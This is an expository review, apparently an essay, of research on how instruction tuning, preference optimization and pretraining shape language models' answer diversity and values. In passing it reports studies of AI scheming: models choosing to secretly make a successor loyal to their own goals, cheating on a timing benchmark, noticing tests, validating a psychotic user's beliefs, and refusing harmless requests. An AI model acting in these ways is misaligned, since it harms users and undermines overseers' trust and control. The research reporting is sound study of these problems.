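| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95% |

On PRISM, both model lines lost most of their diversity by the end of instruction tuning, and DPO reduced it further. Reinforcement learning after DPO made almost no difference.

The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety only because training changed them little, so their figures may not show that reinforcement learning preserves variety. GPT-4.1 mini chose their PRISM answers over the base model's only 52% to 63% of the time, compared with over 90% for the final Think and Instruct models.

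On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, the judge preferred the RL-Zero model trained with general rewards to the base model in 77% of comparisons, but the RL-Zero model's semantic diversity fell by about half, from 0.319 to 0.155. The models trained only on mathematics kept nearly all of their diversity, but the judge preferred them to the base model only slightly more than half the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow answers too, and we don't know how much diversity an RL-Zero model would keep if it became as useful an assistant as the others.

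Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering narrows the Think models' answers. When they made the models skip the reasoning, semantic diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM, but it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353. The Reddit result contradicts their conclusion that skipping the reasoning recovered no diversity on any task. The models wrote worse summaries without reasoning, though, so some of the added variety may be mistakes.

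### Few of the fifteen tasks involve values

Most of the tasks have little to do with values. Three involve summarization, three involve code, three involve mathematics, and two test how well a model follows instructions. Another involves writing stories, which can express values, but two stories can differ completely without expressing conflicting views.

The team puts PRISM and WildBench under "value pluralism", but WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users. The team scores the WildBench answers against checklists, which suit ordinary requests better than contested questions. The final Think model also kept more of the base model's diversity on WildBench (52%, one of the highest figures for any task) than on PRISM (22%, one of the lowest).

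Karouzos and colleagues list the remaining task, TruthfulQA, under reasoning when they describe their experiments, but call it a value-pluralism task when they report that answers to it lost 79% of their diversity. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a model that gives fewer different wrong answers has not lost any legitimate viewpoint. The Think model often settled on the misconception, and taking the most common of its sixteen answers made its accuracy worse, but this is a problem with truth rather than values.

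PRISM is therefore the only one of the fifteen tasks that is clearly relevant to contested values, so the average over all tasks is mostly evidence about other things.

### Varied text and varied values

Results for code show why we can't infer a loss of values from a loss of variety. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests for each solution, the base model's semantic diversity was 0.411 over all solutions but 0.123 over the correct ones. For the final Instruct model, the figures were 0.093 and 0.091. Training therefore reduced diversity mostly by removing wrong solutions.

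On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, a reduction in errors explains very little of the drop in diversity. From the base model to the final Instruct model, diversity fell from 0.349 to 0.154 over all answers and from 0.333 to 0.155 over the correct ones, so training made even the correct answers more alike. Nobody can separate the effect of fewer errors from the narrowing of acceptable answers for PRISM, because there is no list of correct opinions to check the answers against.

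For PRISM, we can at least compare the four measures:

| Model | Lexical | Semantic | Vendi | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.24 | 0.408 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
| Think after SFT | 0.72 | 0.100 | 1.7 | 1.04 |
| Think after DPO | 0.76 | 0.089 | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| Think, final | 0.74 | 0.091 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.68 | 0.141 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.72 | 0.096 | 1.7 | 0.97 |
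| Instruct, final | 0.70 | 0.090 | 1.6 | 0.95 |

After post-training, the models used more varied wording, but their answers became much more alike in meaning. If Karouzos and colleagues had measured only the wording, they would have reported an increase in diversity. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers, fell from 4.6 to 1.6, but it uses the same SBERT similarities as the semantic diversity measure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

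Semantic diversity doesn't measure stance either. Sixteen replies could all support more immigration but argue from economics, religion, history and family life, so their meanings would vary while their stance stayed the same. Sixteen short replies that differ only in whether they end with "so we should admit more people" or "so we should admit fewer" could get a low score, although they disagree about immigration. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect narrowing but can't determine which perspectives a model has lost.

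Logical diversity is the measure closest to stance, and it changed least. After DPO, it rose slightly in both lines on PRISM, from 1.04 to 1.07 and from 0.93 to 0.97, and by 0.01 to 0.05 on WildBench and in story writing. This is the only result in the study that resembles the claim that preference optimization diversifies values, but it is weak evidence because the increases are small and reinforcement learning reversed some or all of each one.

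The score also can't distinguish a divided model from one whose answers are unrelated. Suppose a model writes eight replies in favor of a policy and eight against it. Of the 120 pairs of replies, 56 agree and 64 contradict each other. If the classifier labels each pair with full confidence, the score is 1.07, barely above the 1.00 for sixteen replies on unrelated points. The method also compares replies sentence by sentence, first with first and second with second, so two replies that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the Instruct line lost variety of stance because its score fell below 1, but the score can't establish that.

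A model's priorities may stay the same even if its stances become less varied. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model of polite speech that separates a speaker's priorities from how varied their choices are. It describes, for example, how someone chooses what to tell a friend about a bad cake. Each possible remark has a utility, which is a weighted sum of how informative it is, how kind it is and what impression it gives of the speaker's priorities. The weights represent the speaker's values. The probability of a remark is proportional to exp(α × utility), where α determines how consistently the speaker picks the remark with the highest utility.

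Suppose a speaker can make only two remarks, and the honest one has a utility 1 higher than the kind one. With α = 1, the speaker makes the honest remark 73% of the time, and the entropy of the choice is 0.84 bits. With α = 3, this rises to 95% and the entropy falls by two-thirds, to 0.28 bits, even though the speaker values honesty and kindness exactly as much as before. Post-training could narrow a model's answers in the same way, by making it act more consistently on priorities it already had.

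People who want a model to represent a population would still count this as a loss, because the minority answer has almost disappeared. But answers can vary less without being one-sided. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that Llama 2's chat model gave less varied answers than its base model because most of the chat model's answers presented both perspectives.

### Which stage causes the narrowing

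Most evidence about language models' values can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference optimization. Ye and colleagues note in their review of psychological testing that researchers mainly evaluate fine-tuned models, since those are the ones the public uses. Studies of output diversity disagree about which stage narrows answers most. According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier papers attributed narrowing in storytelling to DPO, in creative tasks to the reward step, and in reasoning to instruction tuning.

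The Olmo 3 study is valuable because it follows the same models through each stage. It summarizes the result as a collapse in diversity at SFT in the Think line and at DPO in the Instruct line. That summary fits the Think line well. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more diversity than had been lost by the end of SFT on only six of the fifteen tasks: two kinds of news summary, two kinds of mathematics, predicting the output of code, and TruthfulQA. On the other nine, including PRISM, the larger loss had happened by the end of SFT.

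The two lines are also not separate routes from the base model. Instruct's instruction tuning started from the Think model that had already been through SFT. If the base model's average diversity is 100, the full sequence for Instruct is:

| Training completed | Average over 15 tasks | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 100 |
| Think SFT | 38 | 25 |
| Instruct SFT | 62 | 35 |
| Instruct DPO | 39 | 24 |
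| Instruct reinforcement learning | 34 | 22 |

The second round of instruction tuning made the answers more varied. DPO then removed almost all of the average gain, and all of the gain on PRISM. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the 2024 claim.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to data. The Think responses came largely from two models, while the Instruct responses came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. This is plausible, since a model trained to imitate mostly two models sees a narrower range of answers. But the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added function-calling examples, and the team acknowledges that the recovery may partly come from retraining a model that had already collapsed. Isolating the effect of the sources would require training the same base model on the same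 prompts with responses from different numbers of models.

The effect of DPO depends on how much variety is left when it starts. In the Think line, DPO removed only 3 points on PRISM, but SFT had already removed 75, so the small loss doesn't show that DPO would have little effect on a more varied model.

DPO increased semantic diversity on a few tasks, none of which involves values. In the Think line, it added 1 to 5 points on one code task and two mathematics tasks. In the Instruct line, it added 21 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but reinforcement learning then removed 37.

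The preference data limits what we can conclude about values. Nobody chose Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs for the opinions they express. The Instruct line added pairs judged by a GPT model, but Karouzos and colleagues don't measure whether the preferred and rejected responses differed in values. Their results show how DPO changed the variety of answers with this data, but not what it would do with pairs chosen to favor one value over another.

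## The case that values are set before preference optimization begins

Bhatia and colleagues found that two widely used preference datasets contain little contrast in values. They conclude that instruction tuning sets a model's values and that preference optimization mostly leaves them unchanged. If they are right, preference optimization neither narrows nor diversifies values much. Other researchers agree that values are set early, but trace them to pretraining.

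### Instruction tuning on two different datasets

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models: Meta's Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained one copy of each on about 256,000 examples from WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. They trained another copy on about 47,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 examples written by people.

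The team saved copies of the models throughout training and used GPT-4o to score each copy's stance on 550 questions, fifty for each of eleven topics, such as abortion, the death penalty and religion. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 25,000 of the answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time.

They describe the changes with two measures:

- Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance over a training stage. If support for immigration goes from 0.40 to 0.55, its drift magnitude is +0.15. The changes in support, neutral and oppose add up to zero.
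- Drift time is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before a stance gets close to its highest or lowest level (within that level's 95% confidence interval). A drift time of 0.09 means that the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training.

Training on WildChat made the 3-billion-parameter Llama model much more neutral on immigration, with a drift magnitude of +0.38 and a drift time of 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca barely changed its neutrality (+0.01) but raised its support by 0.15. These changes match the stances in the training data, where 72.3% of WildChat's examples related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

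Instruction tuning therefore made these models conform to their training data rather than to each other. Two copies of the same base model had different values after tuning.

"Neutral" answers include both refusals and balanced discussions, though. The team examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, which suggests that about 45% of all the relevant WildChat examples are refusals. A model that learns to decline questions about immigration hasn't acquired moderate views on it. Because a refusal presents no positions and a balanced discussion presents several, the neutral score doesn't show whether the range of viewpoints grew or shrank.

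The refusals also complicate the claim that instruction tuning is the source of the values. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF, so instruction tuning on WildChat partly copies the results of another model's preference optimization. The experiment shows which stage changed the Llama and Qwen models, but the values in the data may have come from OpenAI's preference training.

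### How small the later changes are

The team then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO to the instruction-tuned models, using 60,908 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback contains responses from several models, rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of judgments about which response is more helpful or less harmful.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting change as "minimal to no value drift". These are their drift magnitudes for UltraFeedback:

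| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change action | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change action | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
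| Climate change action | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

"Minimal" fairly describes PPO's effect on abortion, but not the table as a whole. Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases, by up to 0.24, which is hard to attribute to noise. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, nearly twice the 0.15 increase in support for immigration from Alpaca, which the team counts as evidence that instruction tuning shapes values. These changes are still smaller than the 0.38 change from WildChat, so instruction tuning can have the larger effect without being the only stage that affects values.

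Fewer refusals could explain much of the pattern. The model in this table is unnamed, but the accompanying text describes the 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on WildChat, which had learned from many refusals. If preference optimization teaches such a model to answer, its neutral score falls even if no response in the data argues for immigration or climate action. Something similar seems to have happened in *where do llm values come from*, a study of Olmo 3's value rankings that found significant changes during DPO. A summary of that work from MATS, a research program that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, attributes most of the change to Olmo becoming less likely to refuse.

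### Preference pairs with a wide value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the modest drift to the small value gap in the preference data. To measure the gap, they had a judge model estimate how likely each response was to support, stay neutral on or oppose the topic, then calculated the Euclidean distance between the estimates for the preferred and rejected responses. The distance is 0 if the two responses have the same stance and about 1.41 if one certainly supports the topic and the other certainly opposes it. It was very small for most pairs in both datasets. The responses differed mainly in length, tone and style, so training on them gives a model little information about which stance to take.

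To test this explanation, the team built a dataset with a wide gap between paired responses. For each of 9,453 prompts on the eleven topics, they had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one response that supported a value and one that opposed it. On how to deal with violent criminals, for example, one response called for the death penalty and the other for rehabilitation. They then trained models on two versions of the data, one with the supporting responses marked as preferred and one with the opposing responses marked as preferred.

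On immigration, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 0.53 when supporting responses were preferred, while SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged. When opposing responses were preferred, DPO raised opposition by 0.46 and lowered support by 0.06. (The main text gives the 0.46 as a change in support, but the full results in the appendix show that it belongs to opposition.)

The appendix covers all eleven topics. Averaging over them gives the following changes in the stance that the data favored:

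| Instruction data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

The WildChat rows are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The Alpaca rows are less reliable because the appendix lists identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, evidently through a copying error, so they could belong to either model.

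DPO's large effect shows that preference optimization can change stances a great deal if the data favors the change. The other conclusions about the methods are less secure. The team writes that PPO largely preserves the values from instruction tuning because its penalty keeps the model close to the reference model. That fits the WildChat rows, but after instruction tuning on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by 0.36 on average, more than DPO did.

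They also write that DPO amplifies stances the model already tends to take but moves the model only partway toward others. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on WildChat fit this pattern, with average changes of 0.44 toward support and 0.23 toward opposition. The Llama model instead moved slightly further toward opposition overall, and on the death penalty it moved 0.81 toward opposition but only 0.30 toward support. These comparisons are rough, since a model that already supports something most of the time has little room to support it more.

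Differences in training settings make it hard to attribute the results to the algorithms themselves. The team trained with DPO at a learning rate of 0.00001, twenty times the rate they used for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model, so DPO might have produced larger drifts for this reason alone. They took the settings from earlier recommendations for each method, which makes the comparison realistic but doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

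Their account of another setting, β, is also confusing. They report that a larger β reduces drift in PPO, where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. For DPO they state the opposite, that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference. β is usually understood to work in the same direction in both methods. DPO multiplies the change in the responses' relative probability by β, so a smaller change satisfies the objective when β is larger.

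A low value gap can't fully explain the small drifts on ordinary data either. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 with UltraFeedback, but by only 0.05 with the synthetic pairs that favored climate action. SimPO raised it by 0.27 and 0.24, respectively. If both tables describe the same Llama model, widening the gap did not increase the drift on this topic for two of the three methods. However, the synthetic dataset is much smaller, so the models trained on it had fewer training steps in which to change.

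### Leaving neutrality can widen the spread of answers

Moving a model's stance can make its answers either more or less varied, depending on where it starts. Suppose a model's answers on immigration are 20% supportive, 75% neutral and 5% opposed. Those starting figures are invented, but the table applies the real drift magnitudes for immigration to them:

| Training | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Entropy |
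|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference optimization | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.99 bits |
| SimPO, UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 1.17 bits |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 1.31 bits |
| DPO, synthetic, support preferred | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.98 bits |
| DPO, synthetic, opposition preferred | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.42 bits |

With ordinary preference data, entropy rises because the model gives fewer of its dominant neutral answers. Preference optimization could therefore diversify answers that instruction tuning had made uniform, as in the 2024 claim, but the cause here would be the large number of refusals in the instruction data. With stronger training toward support, the model moves past the point where its answers are most varied, and entropy returns to about where it began.

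The Llama model's neutrality on abortion fell by 0.86 when DPO used synthetic data favoring support, and its support fell by 0.05 when the data favored opposition. It must therefore have started at least 86% neutral and at least 5% supportive. After DPO, it was at least 89% supportive in the first case and at least 90% opposed in the second. Its stance changed almost completely but was still close to unanimous.

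These entropies describe the average over all fifty questions on a topic, so they don't quite measure answer spread. The five answers to each question would allow a rough estimate of it, but Bhatia and colleagues report only the averages.

### A check on Google's Gemini models

The largest model in these experiments has 8 billion parameters, and developers use far more elaborate training for their products. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research update from 2026, tests a similar idea on much more capable models. The team applied only Gemini's usual instruction tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released versions, which had also been through all the later stages.

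The tests covered several kinds of behavior:

- how often the model made the wrong choice in an alignment dilemma, and how often it noticed that it was in a test;
- how often it refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones;
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up a program that a timing script would measure;
- how often various behaviors appeared in its responses to 50,000 real user prompts.

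The instruction-tuned and released versions of Gemini had very similar scores, which surprised the team. They attribute most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to the combination of pretraining and instruction tuning, but warn that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

This is useful support because it involves production models and a developer's full training process. But the test measures how often a model cheats or refuses, not its stance on immigration or how varied its answers are. It also can't show how much pretraining and instruction tuning each contributed, because the comparison doesn't include a model that has only been pretrained.

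The Google DeepMind team's next update, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing the instruction-tuning examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove the trait. This makes the role of the instruction data less clear, because either the remaining examples carry the trait in some less visible way or part of it comes from elsewhere.

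### The influence of the base model

Bhatia and colleagues left the effects of pretraining for future work, but a result in their appendix hints that the base model matters. The small Llama and Qwen models were trained on the same instruction data (WildChat) and synthetic preference pairs, with the same DPO settings. When the pairs favored opposition to climate action, Llama's opposition rose by 0.57 and Qwen's by only 0.08. The training they shared can't explain this difference, though pretraining isn't the only possible explanation because the models also differ somewhat in size.

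Murthy and colleagues looked for such differences by estimating the weights in their model of polite speech, such as those on informativeness and kindness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in total. They first instruction-tuned each model on the preferred responses. During preference optimization, they repeatedly asked the models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five, and estimated the weights from the models' choices.

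The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, UltraFeedback led to more weight on being informative and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness. But the difference between the two starting models lasted. Whichever dataset and method were used, Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did.

The language models did converge on one measure under PPO, but not under DPO. The measure comes from the model of polite speech and describes the balance between informativeness and kindness that the speaker wants to project, where 1 is purely informative and 0 is purely kind. PPO brought all four combinations of language model and dataset to about 0.7. Under DPO, Qwen moved almost to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced.

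Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the preference data or the optimization method. Their experiment supports only part of this, because both starting models were "Instruct" versions, which their developers had already post-trained. The lasting difference between Qwen and Llama could come from that post-training instead of pretraining.

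### Love and freedom in reward models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the role of pretraining. Developers normally build a reward model by further training an existing language model on preference pairs. The team tested whether the original model's values persist after this training.

They studied ten leading reward models, some based on Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how it scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This method involves no sampling, so temperature has no effect. They compared the scores of words that psychologists associate with agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success") and communion (relationships with others, as in "friends").

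The team used 54 versions of the prompts, half of them positive and half negative, asking for example about the worst thing ever. On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed, as one would expect if the models favor these values. The difference was medium-sized and only relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0. Both groups ranked love and compassion near the top, but only the Llama-based models also ranked freedom there.

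Christian and colleagues traced the difference back by measuring the probabilities that the original language models assigned to the same words. The difference was present in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and also in the versions that had only been pretrained, so it existed before either developer's instruction tuning. The study of polite speech did not include this check of the pretrained versions.

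The team then trained their own reward models from the two instruction-tuned versions, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed during the first third of training, as the Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama model raised its scores for words such as "families". The remaining gap then stayed roughly constant.

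Training on around 100,000 or more preference pairs largely removed the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. But reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team used a technique that preserves the original model's ability to generate text.

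For PPO, this suggests that the starting model can influence the outcome in two ways. The penalty keeps the language model close to its reference, and the reward may favor the values of the model that the reward model was built from. DPO has no separate reward model, so only the first influence applies. However, the evidence is limited to single words, and the word a model ranks highest may not predict the advice it gives someone choosing between a career and a family.

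### Changing what a model reads in pretraining

Comparing Llama with Gemma can't show which part of pretraining matters, because they differ in data, design and much else. One way to look for the cause is to examine the training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political stances in training documents with those of the resulting models on eight issues, including migration and social welfare. The stances had a correlation of 0.88, and the relationship was already present in most base models. This suggests that base models do have a value orientation.

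In the Olmo 3 data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in pretraining, 6.3 to 1 in instruction tuning and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO pairs. A model that leans left after every stage could therefore be keeping an old tendency or learning it again each time, so its lean doesn't show that pretraining fixed its final stances.

Separating these possibilities requires changing the pretraining data while keeping the later stages the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens of text, varying only what the text contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents describing AI systems in high-stakes situations,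 behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test asked each model to act as an AI assistant and choose between two options, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own goals. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained on text without discussion of AI, 51% for the one trained with added stories of bad behavior, and 9% for the one trained with added stories of good behavior. On questions from sources that the team hadn't used to write the stories, the good stories still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad stories made no difference.

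All four models then went through the same instruction tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 preference pairs. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good stories.

The exception is the model trained on the stories of bad behavior, which started with more misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text but ended up with fewer. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of a behavior in pretraining may make it easier for later training to target. Post-training can therefore reverse the ranking of two models as well as preserve it.

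The effect of the good stories may also have lasted partly because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, and not with deception or the pursuit of power, which the test measured. The model with the good stories became slightly more misaligned during post-training, and the team blames this mismatch. Like ordinary preference pairs, in which the two responses express similar values, the later data contained little that would change the measured behavior.

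## The case that preference optimization reorders values

Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data changes a model's stances less than instruction tuning does. Other researchers have found that preference optimization changes which values a model prioritizes and can undo part of what instruction tuning did. Their findings are the closest recent support for the second half of the 2024 claim, that alignment diversifies values. But a change in priorities doesn't necessarily make values more diverse, and in the most detailed study, most of the change during preference optimization comes from the model refusing fewer requests.

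In *where do llm values come from* (July 2026), Xiaoqing Sun, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model at five points in its training: as a base model, after the Think line's instruction tuning, after its own instruction tuning, after direct preference optimization (DPO), and after reinforcement learning. It answered the same 43,960 queries each time, and each query set two of 265 values against each other.

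### How contests between values become a ranking

The judge model rates a reply by comparing it with fourteen sample responses, written by Claude Opus 4, that range from strongly opposing to strongly favoring each of the two values. The value with the higher rating wins the contest.

The Bradley-Terry model then gives every value a score, θ. The probability that value A beats value B is 1/(1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A)), the same formula that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses to rank chatbots from users' votes. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed results most probable. Here is an invented example with three values:

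| Contest | Wins in 100 queries | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty against kindness | 73 to 27 | 1 |
| Kindness against luxury | 73 to 27 | 1 |
| Honesty against luxury | 88 to 12 | 2 |

Scores of 1 for honesty, 0 for kindness and −1 for luxury fit all three results. The scores from the first two rows alone would predict that honesty beats luxury 88% of the time. Such predictions are useful because 265 values form 34,980 pairs, with only about one query per pair. Each value still takes part in about 330 contests on average, which is enough to place it in the ranking.

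The method assumes that a model's priorities can be ranked on a single scale. If honesty beats kindness, kindness beats luxury, and luxury beats honesty, each 73 times in 100, all three values get a score of 0, as if the model had no preferences. The wording of a query can also favor one side, so *brief explorations in llm value rankings* adds a term to the formula to correct for this.

Scores are also relative. Suppose training raises a model's typical rating for goal orientation from 4 to 6 but leaves its rating for trauma responsiveness at 5. Trauma responsiveness now loses comparisons with goal orientation that it used to win, although the model's replies favor it as much as before.

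### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Sun and colleagues compared the rankings at successive stages using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With three values, swapping the top two gives 0.5.

The order of Olmo's values changed most during its own instruction tuning and during DPO, less during the Think line's instruction tuning, and least during reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of Olmo's answers fell most during the Think line's instruction tuning, which was not one of the stages that reordered its values most.

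Many of the changes involved safety. The team calls values such as age-appropriateness and trauma responsiveness "safe", and values such as luxury, goal orientation and sexual freedom "non-safe". The labels are loose, since goal orientation, for example, is not dangerous. The base model ranked the safe values low, which the team expected because a model trained only to predict the next token tends to comply with harmful requests. Instruction tuning, which included examples written for safety, moved the safe values up. DPO moved them back down, and the final model gave safety little priority.

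In one case, the model learned during DPO to validate the beliefs of a user who seemed to be experiencing psychosis. The team traced this to individual preference pairs and found that the most influential pair favored answering over refusing. But the data also contained pairs that favored refusing, and tracing the influence of single pairs can't explain why those pairs didn't outweigh the others.

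Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, also found that Olmo's DPO data made models comply more with harmful requests. According to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the researchers could change one part of Olmo's training and compare the result with the official models. Their work supports the finding for Olmo but can't show that other developers' preference data has the same effect.

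### Refusals move many values at once

For some values, the sample responses that most strongly favor the value are consistently refusals. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining to reproduce a song. A model that refuses more often will therefore score higher on all such values, regardless of which it would choose if they conflicted.

Suppose that refusing a set of requests favors copyright and child safety, while answering them favors creativity and luxury. If a model refuses 70% of the requests, copyright and child safety score 0.85 higher than creativity and luxury. If training reduces its refusals to 30%, they score 0.85 lower. The two pairs of values have swapped places only because the model refuses less often.

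To measure this effect, Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score, the share of refusals among the sample responses that most favor it. They compared these scores with the value rankings of twelve leading models. Claude models tended to rank values with high refusal scores near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did the opposite. How often a model refuses can therefore explain much of how it ranks values.

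In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short workshop paper on the same research, Sun, Conmy and Engels attribute most of the change in Olmo's values during DPO to a lower tendency to refuse. They tried to predict the change from the preference data without training the model. For each pair of responses, they measured how the model's internal activations differed between the preferred and rejected response, then checked how closely that difference matched the direction associated with each value. The predictions had a strong rank correlation with the actual changes (0.741), but Sun and colleagues think the method was probably detecting the simpler shift away from refusing.

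The team also built a second evaluation to reduce the effect of refusals. They generated new queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, with sample responses that contained no refusals. Olmo's values still changed, so refusals can't fully explain the changes. The changes also still correlated with the refusal scores from the original test, though less strongly. The team suggests that a broader tendency toward safety links these values, so they rise and fall together even when the model answers every query.

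This leaves some evidence of reordering beyond refusals, but not of 265 values moving independently. When the team analyzed how models represent values internally, they found two main directions of difference, one separating safe from non-safe values and the other separating emotion from logic. The second evaluation is also limited by its milder queries, which may give a model less reason to put safety first.

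### The preferred response can still be less safe than the model's own

Further experiments by Sun and colleagues show that the difference in values between paired responses doesn't determine how a model changes. They trained one copy of the instruction-tuned Olmo on a smaller version of its DPO data and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected labels swapped. The value gap was identical both times, but the swapped labels produced larger changes, mostly increases in values associated with refusing. The team concludes that it was easier to make this model safer than to reverse what it had learned during instruction tuning.

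Another experiment used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the preferred response in each pair is safer than the rejected one. Training on these pairs still made Olmo less safe. The team attributes this to even the preferred responses being much less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own. Teaching the model to favor the better of two bad responses can then make its own responses more like both. A measure that compares only the two responses in a pair, such as the value gap, would not detect this.

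### Training one value at a time

Ordinary preference data mixes many values, which makes it hard to see how one affects another. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time. They started from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and first gave each neutral instruction tuning on 19,748 examples. Before this tuning, they used another model to remove any example relevant to the 66 values they planned to test, which came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

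For 49 of the values, the team found 4,000 preference pairs in which one response clearly fit the value better than the other. They used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each value, then tested all 66 values on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

The measure is how much training changed the rate at which a model acts on a value, divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If a model acted on a value 40% of the time before training and 70% afterward, it covered half the distance to 100%, so it scores 0.5. If the rate fell from 40% to 20%, it covered half the distance to 0%, so it scores −0.5.

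Training consistently moved models toward the target value, and it also moved other values. The team could partly predict which ones from the model's activations when it applied the values in context. Values with similar activations tended to move together, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for the best methods. The correlation was only 0.05 for similarity between the values' written descriptions, so a developer can't tell which other values will move just by reading the definitions.

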